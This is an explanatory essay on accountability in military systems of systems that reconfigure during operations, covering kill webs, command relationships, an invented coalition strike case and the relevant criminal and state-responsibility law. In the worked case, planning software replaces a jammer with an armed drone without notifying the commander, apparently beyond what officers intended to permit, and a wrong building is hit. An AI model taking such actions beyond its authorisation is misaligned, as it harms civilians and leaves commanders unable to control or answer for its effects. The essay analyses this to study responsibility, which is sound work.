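# Accountability for effects in military systems of systems that change during operations

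## What a military system of systems is and how it changes during an operation

A military system of systems is a group of sensors, weapons, software and cyber units that together do something none of them could do alone, although each has its own purpose and its own managers. In integrated air defence, for example, a communications network links radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and guns that often belong to different services and sometimes to different states. Armed forces now want to link far more of their systems in this way, and to rearrange the parts during an operation, partly by software. This rearranging makes accountability hard. Someone approves a plan with certain machines, tasks and commanders in mind. If all of these have changed by the time a building collapses or a power supply fails, it may be unclear who has to explain the outcome and bear the consequences.

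In October 2026 the US Army gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2, its system of linked command hardware and software, to more units (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Unlocking the Force* describes the Pentagon's wider aim, called combined joint all-domain command and control, as linking every service's sensors and shooters so that data arrives in time to be useful. Britain's counterpart is the Digital Targeting Web, which the government announced in May 2025.

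### Two tests and four types

Engineers usually start from the definition of a system of systems that Maier (1998) proposed in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, which requires two kinds of independence. Operational independence means that each component can still do useful work for its own users when separated from the rest. Managerial independence means that different organisations acquire the components and continue to run them, at least partly for their own purposes. A missile does not qualify, because nobody runs its motor, body or sensor for a purpose apart from the missile. An air defence network qualifies if no single authority buys or commands all of it. It would not qualify if one organisation bought and ran everything and removed whatever allowed the parts to work alone. The definition does not depend on distance or complexity, so a network aboard one ship can qualify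 while one spread over hundreds of square miles does not.

Emergence also matters for accountability, though it is not one of the tests. It means that the whole behaves in ways nobody would predict from the parts, even when they understand each part well. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, illustrates this with a fictional scene set in 2035. A commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers at a suspected enemy tank. One drone classifies the vehicle as the tank, while the other classifies it, with equal confidence, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents any human from settling the disagreement. Each drone might have passed its own tests, but according to *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, a full end-to-end test after every change to a component is often too expensive. An officer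 who approves a combination may therefore be approving something that nobody has tested as a whole.

Systems of systems also differ in how much power the centre has over the parts. In a directed one, a central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, and the parts, though able to work alone, normally do as the centre requires. Most integrated air defence networks are of this kind. An acknowledged one has agreed objectives, a designated manager and resources, but the parts keep their own owners, funding and goals, so the manager obtains changes by agreement. In a collaborative one the centre cannot compel anybody and the members take part more or less voluntarily, as the networks that make up the Internet do. A virtual one has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose; Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies. (The acknowledged type is a later addition to Maier's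 list.)

Military coalitions do not fit neatly into one of these types. SEBoK notes that most real cases combine types and that the mix can change over time. The label still matters because people act on it. Maier's example is a battle management system shared by several services of one country. Central control is likely to be much weaker across service boundaries than within them, and procedures that secure cooperation within one service may not secure it between two. Builders and operators who mistake a collaborative arrangement for a directed one have less control than they believe and expect cooperation that they do not reliably get. This mistake should be easier to make between sovereign states, and harder to correct.

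### Effects, kill chains and kill webs

Militaries call what such a group produces an effect. Under NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's senior doctrine publication, a force acts to change a system in the space where it operates, and that change is the effect. NATO sorts effects into physical, virtual and cognitive ones; cognitive effects are changes in what people think. The effects that matter here are physical ones, such as a destroyed building, and cyber ones, where an action alters data, or alters or stops a service that computers run. Effects also cause further effects, which NATO calls second- and third-order effects and expects commanders to consider beforehand.

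A kill chain is the series of steps from noticing a possible target to judging the result of an attack on it. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which tells industry what the UK Ministry of Defence needs, uses a common six-step version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means establishing where it is. Targeting it, in this narrow sense, means deciding whether to attack it and with what. In the simplest case, a single crew does all six steps.

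A kill web replaces the single path with many possible ones. Officials use the phrase rather loosely. Forces News' *US Army wants single integrated kill web among allies* reports that the US Army's commander for Europe and Africa wants such a web, but barely indicates where it would end. The British announcement reposted as UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command* gives a more concrete example, in which a naval radar or a satellite identifies a threat and an F-35 jet, a drone or an offensive cyber operation deals with it. A defence official told the defence publisher Janes that the principle is to connect any sensor to a full range of "effectors", meaning anything that can produce an effect.

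A commander can write down in advance who performs each step in a chain, but in a web the path from sensor to weapon may take shape only minutes before the attack and may differ for the next target. Someone must therefore be able to reconstruct who took part. The UK Ministry of Defence asks industry, among other questions, how to present an auditable record of the digital decision chain.

### Command, control and borrowed units

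*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Australia distinguishes command from control. Command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower. It is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations "not normally under their command", so one commander can use another's units.

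A commander who borrows a unit can have more or less authority over it. *Joint Staff Organization*, an old US Army course text, describes operational control as the authority to organise forces, assign them tasks, set goals and direct the mission. This authority excludes logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation and unit training, which stay with the parent organisation. Tactical control is more limited, covering the detailed and usually local direction of forces during an operation. A drone squadron on loan might have one superior who tells it where to fly, another who decides which missions it takes on, and a parent service that trains and disciplines its crews. In a support relationship, one commander assists another without coming under that commander's orders.

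These arrangements can change with the operation. Under NATO's *AJP-3.3*, which covers air operations, the alliance's air commander can appoint deputies to support particular joint commanders. The air commander can delegate operational control of forces to these deputies while keeping operational control of the deputies themselves. The air tasking order, which schedules missions for a given period, lists flights under the tactical command or tactical control of the air commander or a deputy, along with other missions in the same area. Aircraft on the same schedule may therefore take orders from different people.

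Allies also do not always interpret the rules the same way. France entered a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.2*, the doctrine for land operations, objecting that the description of the land commander's duties was incomplete and did not mention operational control of assigned forces. In the French view, the land commander does exercise that control, by delegation from the joint force commander. The dispute is over one sentence drafted in peacetime, but during an operation the same disagreement would be about whose orders to follow.

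### Four things that can change

Reconfiguration is any change during use to the set of participating systems, their tasks, their software or who commands them. Maier observed that even a centrally run air defence network may face "sudden (and violent)" reconfiguration, and that designers provide fallback modes down to a gunner working alone with binoculars. Such changes are mostly responses to loss. The newer aim is to reconfigure deliberately, for speed, and the British documents on the Digital Targeting Web describe all four kinds of change.

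The Challenge Book describes uses that the ministry wants, not equipment in service. The government has promised a first working version of the Digital Targeting Web in 2026 and the web itself in 2027, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence institute RUSI in November 2026. Janes reported that a first version has already been trialled in Norway with the UK Commando Force. RUSI adds that the initiative was never meant to deliver a single product. There may therefore never be a finished web that anyone could approve once and for all.

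The most visible change during an operation is in which systems belong to the system of systems. The UK Ministry of Defence wants coalition partners to have access to the data they need for a mission. Permissions would depend on time and context and apply to systems and software as well as people, and computers would largely administer them. In the ministry's example, a British carrier group and its allies share data automatically as the need arises, and targeting information goes to a suitable effector. An allied ship could therefore enter or leave the targeting process without an officer approving each connection.

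Tasks can change even faster. *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes software that creates surveillance tasks and assigns them to drones and other sensors as targets appear or sensors become free. Dstl has demonstrated the software at a NATO exercise. In one of the ministry's scenarios, AI similarly re-tasks drones for continuous surveillance. In both examples the software redirects sensors, not weapons, and the ministry requires humans to remain "in the loop" for targeting decisions.

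The ministry wants units to adopt new software modules without long downtime, and "mission owners" to combine components to suit the operation. It also wants automated reviews of each update, so that the duty holder, the official in charge of the system's safety, can judge the new risk quickly. Dstl is working on the same problem through its AI Passport, an architecture for plugging AI components into military equipment. The ministry has not yet settled how to keep approvals up to date in a system that changes this often.

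The British sources have the least material on changes in command. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a hypothetical carrier group that is under NATO command and leads the coordination of the allies' targeting. Coordination carries less authority than command, and the examples of formal change are the delegations in NATO's air doctrine. There is still pressure to move authority during operations. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from August 2026, recommends changes in the delegation of authority, as well as new technology, to make targeting faster.

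A coalition in combat looks much more like a civilian crisis-response system than an air traffic management system, although some of the coalition's components are weapons. A crisis-response system comes together when the need arises and changes while people are using it. In air traffic management, as SEBoK describes it, any need for the system to evolve leads to a formal engineering process and a new qualification.

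### The worked case

In the following invented operation, two states are fighting on the same side. State X supplies a surveillance drone and a cyber team. State Y supplies a group of strike drones and the planning software, which matches available units to tasks. At the start, Commander A has tactical control of the strike drones, and the approved plan gives one of the morning's tasks to a jammer, a device that drowns out an enemy's signals.

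| Time | Event | Kind of change or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Tactical control of the strike drones passes from Commander A to Commander B | Change of command |
| 09:14 | The planning software replaces the jammer with an armed drone | Change of tasks; the jammer drops out |
| 09:16 | The cyber team disables an electricity substation | Cyber effect |
| 09:17 | The armed drone hits the wrong building | Physical effect |
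| 09:40 | A clinic loses its backup power | Later effect |

This is closest to an acknowledged system of systems because the two states share an objective, but each still owns what it brought. Commander B could easily mistake it for a directed one. The transfer at 09:10 covers only the authority to direct the strike drones. It does not cover State X's surveillance drone or cyber team, or State Y's planning software.

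At 09:14, when Commander B has held the drones for four minutes, the software substitutes an armed drone for a jammer, and three minutes later the building is hit. The substitution changes the kind of effect as well as the equipment, because a jammer would have left every building standing. It also goes further than the British examples, because the software reassigns a weapon. The armed drone is one of State Y's strike drones, so it falls under Commander B's tactical control.

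The clinic has been running on a 24-minute backup supply since the substation went down. The timeline contains no software update. It also omits the two commanders' nationalities and whether either of them saw the 09:14 substitution before the drone struck.

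## Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

After the armed drone hits the wrong building at 09:17, people will ask who is responsible. They may be asking about authority, responsibility, accountability or liability, and the answer may differ for each.

| Notion | Meaning | Question about the 09:17 strike |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The right to decide or act, which comes from someone entitled to grant it | Who had the right to send an armed drone? |
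| Responsibility | A duty to see that something happens properly or, looking back, being the one to whom others properly ascribe an outcome | Whose job was it to check the target, and whose failure was it? |
| Accountability | The obligation to explain an outcome to others and bear consequences for it | Who must explain the strike, and to whom? |
| Liability | Exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to repair harm | Whom can a court punish, and who must pay? |

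The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the doctrinal source of the five elements of command, divides them into what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and what a commander does (make decisions and lead). This distinction is useful for thinking about machines, because software can take over part of the decision-making, such as matching units to tasks, without acquiring responsibility, authority or accountability. The doctrine predates the force's AI policy, which Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported in March, but it already treats command as dependent on actions only humans can perform.

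### Authority

Authority moves down a military hierarchy through grants. In Australia, the Defence Act 1903 gives command of the force to its chief, who assigns parts of it to other commanders. Those commanders can let subordinates decide certain matters in their name. A grant can be as narrow as the one Commander B receives at 09:10. Several people can hold different kinds of authority over one unit, as with a drone squadron on loan, but the Australian Defence Force gives command authority to an individual, not a group.

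Software can have authority in the modest sense that someone entitled to do so permits it to take certain steps without asking. At 09:14 the planning software plainly had the power to replace the jammer with an armed drone, but whether it had the authority depends on what somebody had permitted beforehand. If an officer who was thinking of sensors and jammers permitted it to substitute any available unit, that permission may not cover a weapon. It is also not obvious that a permission Commander A accepted still holds under Commander B. The 09:10 transfer doesn't settle either question, because it covered the drones but not the software.

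The Australian Defence Force tells commanders to ask who owns a risk and, if someone else does, to pass the decision up or down to that person. A human officer in the software's place could have done this, but software does it only if somebody has programmed it to.

### Responsibility before and after the event

Responsibility can mean a duty held beforehand, such as making sure that the drone is aimed at the right building, or a judgement made afterwards about whose doing the outcome was. Devitt (2022), writing about harm to civilians by teams of people and AI, uses a finer division from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Role responsibility concerns whose duty it is to act. Moral and legal responsibility concern who must answer for an outcome. Virtue responsibility is about how trustworthy a person or organisation is, and causal responsibility means only that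 one event made another happen.

A machine can have causal responsibility. The planning software has some for the strike, because the jammer it replaced could not have destroyed anything. But causing an effect does not by itself create a duty to explain it, as when a storm causes a shipwreck.

Moral blame requires more. On Devitt's account, the person's action must have caused the harm, or contributed significantly to it, and must have been faulty. An action can be faulty even if the person did not intend harm. A reckless person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person never considers the probable consequences. The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. If nobody told Commander B about the 09:14 substitution, B did not understand the situation and is probably not blameworthy, unless B caused that ignorance,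 for example by switching off the software's alerts.

A person can also be to blame for an earlier choice. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drunk driver who, at the moment of the crash, can neither perceive the road properly nor avoid the accident, but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving. An officer who had allowed the planning software to assign weapons without notifying anyone would be in a similar position. That officer may have been unable to stop the strike at 09:17, but could have prevented it earlier by choosing different settings.

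Commanders can delegate responsibility for tasks, but under Australian doctrine they keep overall responsibility. Delegation therefore adds a responsible person without removing one, so responsibility does not have to be divided into shares of a whole. The officer who chose the settings and the commander who directs the drones can both be responsible for the same strike, though for different failures.

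### Accountability without fault, and liability

The Australian Defence Force is much stricter about accountability than Devitt is about blame. Its commanders must answer for events that happen while they are in command, even if they knew nothing about them, played no part in them and did nothing wrong. The force's doctrine cites General Joseph Votel as a model. As head of US Central Command, he testified to a Senate committee in March 2017 about a raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died and an aircraft was lost. The military estimated that there were also between four and twelve civilian casualties. Votel accepted responsibility for all of it because, as commander, he was answerable for everything done or not done in his region.

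The consequences can include removal from command, court martial, dismissal and trial, but punishment is not usually the purpose of accountability. The Australian Defence Force traces most errors to misunderstood expectations, or to a gap between what people expect of a force and what it can do, and punishing someone corrects neither problem. The 09:14 substitution could well be an error of this kind, if the officers who relied on the software had never realised it might assign a weapon.

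A commander who delegates a task and the authority to carry it out remains accountable for the mission. Accountability can pass from one commander to the next, as the idea of a commander's "watch" implies. In the worked case, Commander B took over tactical control but not full command, so it is unclear how much of the existing arrangement, including the software's settings, B must answer for after seven minutes.

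Several people can be accountable for the same event, but to different parties. The cyber team answers to State X for the substation, while whoever runs the planning software answers to State Y. Each might give a full and honest account of its own part without anyone having a duty to explain how the parts combined.

Liability depends on the law, so it can fall on someone different or on nobody. Commander B may owe a full explanation and lose the command without having committed a crime. Under Australian criminal law, for example, a commander's guilt depends on what the commander knew or was reckless about. A state may owe reparation even if none of its officers is guilty of anything. Several parties can be liable for the same harm, and a contract can settle which of them pays, but nobody can transfer a prison sentence to someone else. A legislature could in principle make a machine liable,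 much as it does companies, but people would still have to set aside the money for any compensation.

### Why accountability cannot pass to a machine

In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The second, listed in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019), is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Article 36 (2019), a group that campaigns on weapons, thought this useful to affirm but arguably obvious.

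The principles are not binding, and the states affirmed them without prejudice to later talks. In November 2026 a UN conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The idea has still spread. *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a 2024 blueprint from the state-led REAIM summits, extends it from accountability to responsibility. *Pathways to Action*, REAIM's 2026 text, assigns legal and ethical responsibility to states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms".

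None of these texts argues for the claim. In the 2019 principle it is the reason for keeping humans responsible, and no further reason stands behind it. The missing argument goes roughly like this:

1. Accountability can pass only to something capable of holding it.
2. To hold it, one must be able to give reasons for an outcome, to face a sanction and to be moved by that sanction.
3. Every machine fails at least one of these conditions.
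4. So accountability cannot pass to a machine, although tasks and limited authority can.

Machines come closest to meeting the condition about reasons. Planning software can record which data led to a substitution, and a language model can add a fluent explanation. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even the developers cannot see how systems trained on large datasets get from input to output, which makes such an explanation hard to check. They also hold that machines only execute processes and never decide or choose, which would mean that a machine has no reasons of its own to give.

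Some philosophers require less. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility Flemisch and colleagues discuss, ask in part whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. If the planning software would have kept the jammer had its data shown people inside the building, it would respond to a reason, at least in a thin sense. This test is only one part of a theory about people, but it makes the lack of reasons a weak ground for excluding all machines from responsibility.

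Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that nobody could hold a robot liable because machines cannot be punished. By contrast, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) argued that a program can be accountable as the source of a harm even if it lacks the mental states that responsibility requires, and that people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. But being the source of a harm is closer to causal responsibility than to accountability in the sense of an obligation to explain. State Y could withdraw its planning software after the strike, much as an army removes an officer from command, but this would not necessarily be a punishment, since building managers also take faulty lifts out of service without intending to punish them.

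Accountability therefore depends mainly on being moved by the sanction. An officer who dreads a court martial takes more care beforehand. A developer can also penalise software in training until it makes fewer bad substitutions, and someone who cares only about behaviour might call this enough. The usual reply is that the penalty has to matter to whoever receives it, and there is little reason to think it matters to planning software.

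Devitt reports Neta Crawford's claim that military organisations should themselves be moral agents, and the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. If accountability required such feelings, states could not be accountable either, yet REAIM expects them to be. A better reason for holding states accountable but not software is that a sanction on a state reaches people who mind it and can change what the state does. A sanction on software may also reach such people, but they are its owners and users, who ought to be accountable in the first place.

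The argument is convincing for planning software and drones, but it does not prove its conclusion for every possible machine. This limit may matter less to armed forces than it seems, because the Australian Defence Force does not allow commanders to shed accountability by delegating, even to a human subordinate who can give reasons, face a sanction and care about the sanction. A machine that met all three conditions would be accountable alongside the commander.

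### What a transfer between people and machines can mean

Accountability cannot literally be transferred between people and machines, although some proposals describe such transfers. These proposals make sense if "transfer" means that accountability passes from one person to another when a machine takes over a task.

Suppose a human planner in State Y matched units to tasks until an officer switched on the planning software to do it. The software now has the task and limited authority to make substitutions, but accountability for those substitutions passes from the planner to the officer. If the planner later takes the task back, the planner becomes accountable for new substitutions, and the officer remains accountable for those the software made. The software is never accountable, so a log that listed it as the accountable party would be wrong.

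The CCW principles fit this reading because they call for a responsible chain of human command and control. REAIM adds practical measures, including audit trails, digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. Careless wording can still obscure which person is responsible. The CCW principles warn against anthropomorphising autonomous weapons, and Article 36 criticised even other critics of these weapons for arguing that the weapons will be unable to apply the rules on proportionality, because this implies that the duty to apply those rules belongs to the machine and not to people.

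### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

Naming an accountable person achieves little if that person could not have affected the outcome. Frank Flemisch, who studies how people and automated systems work together, and his colleagues have a rule for this. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

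The symbols compare how much of a task each notion covers and do not represent measured quantities. Ability includes time, information and equipment as well as skill. Control is the influence someone actually exerts on the outcome. It should lie with those who have both ability and authority, and whoever has more control should bear more responsibility. In their 2024 version, Flemisch and colleagues extend the rule to autonomy (freedom from overriding outside influence) and accountability. People should be accountable for a situation only if they have enough ability, autonomy and authority to control it.

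Commander B has the authority to stop the armed drone between 09:14 and 09:17, because tactical control of the strike drones includes it, and on most views B also has the responsibility. If the software sends no alert, however, B has almost no ability to stop the drone, because B does not know about the strike. B's authority and responsibility then both exceed B's ability, which breaks the rule. An alert at 09:14 would give B three minutes to compare the new task with the approved plan and recall the drone, which might or might not be enough.

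State Y could fix the mismatch by making the software wait for B's approval before it assigns a task to any weapon, which would increase B's ability. It could instead make the officer who sets the software's rules responsible for substitutions, if that officer has the time and knowledge to foresee them.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the Australian standard, under which B answers for the strike regardless of knowledge or fault. The Australian doctrine is itself divided, since the Australian Defence Force also treats the power and ability to do what others expect as a precondition of responsibility, and admits that strict accountability can look cruel when it falls on good commanders. The danger is that people end up accountable for a machine they were never really able to control, for which Flemisch and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

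The conflict eases if the two parts of accountability, explaining and bearing consequences, follow different standards. B directed the drones, so B should have to explain the strike, whatever B knew at the time. The consequences for B should depend on what B could have done in those three minutes. If B could have done nothing, whoever let the software assign a weapon without notifying anyone should bear the heavier consequences.

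## Who answers in law when command changes hands

Suppose the building the drone hit at 09:17 was civilian. Three bodies of law could apply to the strike. Individual criminal responsibility applies to people who commit war crimes or help others commit them. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. State responsibility requires a state to make reparation for the unlawful acts of its forces, even if no individual is guilty. The 09:10 handover hardly matters for individual criminal responsibility, but it affects who counts as the superior and possibly which state owes reparation.

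### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, meaning that the accused meant to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the intent or knowledge the crime requires. Someone who attacks a house in the honest belief that it is an enemy command post has therefore not committed the first crime, even if the belief was careless.

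Some courts have set a lower threshold. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits wilful attacks on civilians. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilful" covers recklessness but not negligence. On that reading, an officer who saw a serious risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway could be guilty.

In the worked case, everyone involved may have made an honest mistake or no mistake. The staff approved a plan that used a jammer. Commander B may not have seen the substitution, and the crew of the armed drone may have assumed that somebody had checked the target. Suppose also that an analyst watching the feed from State X's surveillance drone knew that a family lived in the building, but expected only a jammer. Together, these people knew enough to see that the strike was wrong. Criminal law, however, does not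 combine one person's knowledge with another person's act, so what the analyst knew about the family cannot be added to the crew's attack.

Even without AI, people can blame each other for a strike. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes in which the officer estimating casualties blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the estimate. Software makes two further elements of a crime harder to prove. It may be unclear whether an attack that results from a system failure counts as the user's act. A court must also decide whether the harm was foreseeable enough to count as caused by the user, which may be impossible if nobody can explain the software's output. Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so any account of how courts would rule is a prediction. National courts martial can still punish negligence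 or dereliction of duty, which are lesser offences that require a less culpable state of mind.

### Do machines make the gap worse?

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this gap is a weak objection to autonomous weapons because human warfare already has it. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no crime. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, if the soldier had no reason to suspect a fault. Heller thinks the gap that machines create matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because machines lack the biases and negative emotions that lead people to misidentify targets.

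Bo accepts that the gap exists but rejects the comparison. Armed forces mostly use AI in teams of people and machines, so a purely human error can seldom be compared with a purely mechanical one. A person may make the final mistake only because earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. The accuracy figures are also weak. A system's score on test data may not hold in new circumstances, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful.

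Part of the dispute is over whether to count the number of unpunished strikes or their share. In an invented example, human crews hit 100 wrong buildings and courts convict someone for 10 of the strikes, while crews using AI hit 50 and courts convict nobody. The number of unpunished strikes falls from 90 to 50, which is an improvement by Heller's measure and benefits the people living nearby. But the share that goes unpunished rises from 90% to 100%, and a force that never has to answer for a wrong strike has less reason to reduce the remaining 50.

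Bo argues more convincingly that the existing gap is partly a matter of choice. The law concentrates on intended harm, governments show little will to pursue unintended harm, and calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. Bo expects criminal law to shift towards punishing failures to supervise, and towards a mental element based on knowledge or risk. An officer who knew that the planning software could assign weapons and left it unsupervised would then be an obvious defendant.

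That shift would need new legislation or bold judges, since the Rome Statute contains no general crime of reckless attack. It could also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents showing that pilots continued to take the blame as automation took over more of the flying. One source told +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, an Israeli AI system, before authorising a bombing. A duty to supervise at that speed would expose people to prosecution for harm they had little chance to prevent.

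### Seven minutes as a commander

Many people see the commander as the solution, according to Bo. Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by those under their command or control, and where necessary to suppress and report them. Article 86 allows penalties for a superior who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is similar. A military commander is guilty if:

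1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it; and
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

The worked case does not meet the first condition. If everyone made an honest mistake, no subordinate committed a crime for which Commander B could answer. The planning software cannot be the guilty subordinate, a point Alessandra Spadaro makes in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. To test the remaining conditions, suppose instead that one of State Y's drone operators recognised the building as a home and struck it anyway.

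Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crime, as appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Čelebići* case in 2001. The tribunal's trial judgment in *Kunarac*, from the same year, applied the test to fighters who served under someone only temporarily, and required that person to have had effective control of them when they committed the crime. Seven minutes is therefore not too short in itself. Commander B could order the operator to stop, which is an ability to prevent the crime. Tactical control gives B no power to discipline the operator, but B could report the crime to State Y. The harder question is whether the crews would in fact have obeyed B at 09:17. If they were still taking their instructions from Commander A, the 09:10 transfer would be weak evidence of B's control.

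Handovers also limit what a new commander must answer for. In *Hadžihasanović* (2003), the tribunal's appeal judges ruled three to two that a commander is not criminally responsible for failing to punish crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took over. If an operator had committed a crime at 09:05, B would not be guilty under this rule for failing to punish it. A would have had only five minutes left in command to respond, but could still have reported the crime afterwards.

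The two treaties differ on what the superior must have known. Under Additional Protocol I, the superior must have had some warning information. The *Čelebići* judges accepted that this information need only have been available, even if the superior never read it. An unopened message reporting that the operator intended to attack a home could therefore count against B. The Rome Statute's "should have known" goes further and can cover a commander who negligently failed to find out. Under both treaties, the knowledge must concern a crime, and B could not learn that anyone was about to commit one from a 09:14 alert showing only that an armed drone had replaced a jammer.

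The ICC's acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba is the leading decision on the measures a commander must take. Bemba led a Congolese armed movement whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but its Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, and that a commander need not take every measure a court can think of afterwards. It did not reject the finding that he had effective control.

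A coalition commander can face similar difficulties, since one state's officer usually cannot investigate another state's crews. *Bemba* would probably protect B if B reported the operator and State Y then did nothing. It would not help B much if B had sent no report, because sending one was well within B's power. It also would not excuse B for watching the operator aim at a home and giving no order to stop.

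### Which state answers

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Four articles matter most for the strike.

| Article | Rule | Application to the 09:17 strike |
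|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state answers for its own organs, including its armed forces | State Y answers for its drone crews and for the officials who run its software |
| 6 | A state answers for an organ that another state has placed at its disposal, if the organ is exercising the borrowing state's governmental authority | State X answers for the crews only if State Y really lent them to it |
| 16 | A state answers for helping another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful for the helper | State X may answer for its surveillance if it knew what made the strike unlawful |
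| 47 | If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can claim against each, but cannot recover more than its loss | States X and Y could both face a claim |

If Commander B serves State Y, attribution is simple, because the crews and their commander belong to the same state. If B serves State X, State Y might argue that it had lent the crews to State X. The Commission's commentary requires the borrowed organ to act under the exclusive direction and control of the borrowing state. Tactical control is unlikely to meet that standard when State Y still runs the software that assigns the drones.

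Courts have moved towards examining who controlled the troops of multinational forces in practice. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints against states with troops in Kosovo, partly because the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force there. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the same court attributed a detention in Iraq to the United Kingdom, finding that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the British troops. In 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for some of its UN peacekeepers' conduct at Srebrenica and accepted that the same conduct can be attributed to both a state and the UN.

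*Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) is closer to the worked case. In 2004 Dutch soldiers in Iraq were serving in a multinational division under a British officer when a car came under fire at their checkpoint and a passenger died. The European Court found that the Netherlands had kept full command of its troops and had not placed them at Britain's disposal. The court made that finding to decide whether the case fell within Dutch jurisdiction, and the breach it found was an inadequate investigation. By the same reasoning, however, State Y's crews would remain State Y's organs after the 09:10 transfer. If B was State X's officer, State X would still answer for B's own conduct, including a failure to stop the drone.

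A state is responsible for an act attributed to it only if the act also breaches one of its legal obligations. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the law when its forces make a reasonable mistake after proper checks. But a state has a weaker excuse than an individual when the relevant knowledge was divided among its own people. If State Y's intelligence staff knew about the family and its drone crew did not, a tribunal could treat the failure to pass on the information as State Y's own failure. In the worked case, though, the analyst who knew belongs to State X and the crew to State Y, so the problem of divided knowledge arises again between the two states, unless sharing the information was itself a feasible precaution.

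A successful claim would also need a claimant and a court. The injured state may be the enemy, and victims can seldom bring a claim under the law of war themselves. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

### A legal review of something that did not yet exist

Legal reviews are meant to identify unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

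The events of 09:14 do not fit this procedure well. State Y may have reviewed the armed drone on the assumption that trained staff would choose its tasks. It may not have reviewed the planning software at all, if officials regarded it as a scheduling tool. Bo notes that software that advises on targets can work much like a weapon that selects them, up to the point of applying force, and that armed forces could convert one into the other. The combination of State X's surveillance, State Y's software and the armed drone formed during the operation, and nobody acquired or adopted it in the ordinary sense.

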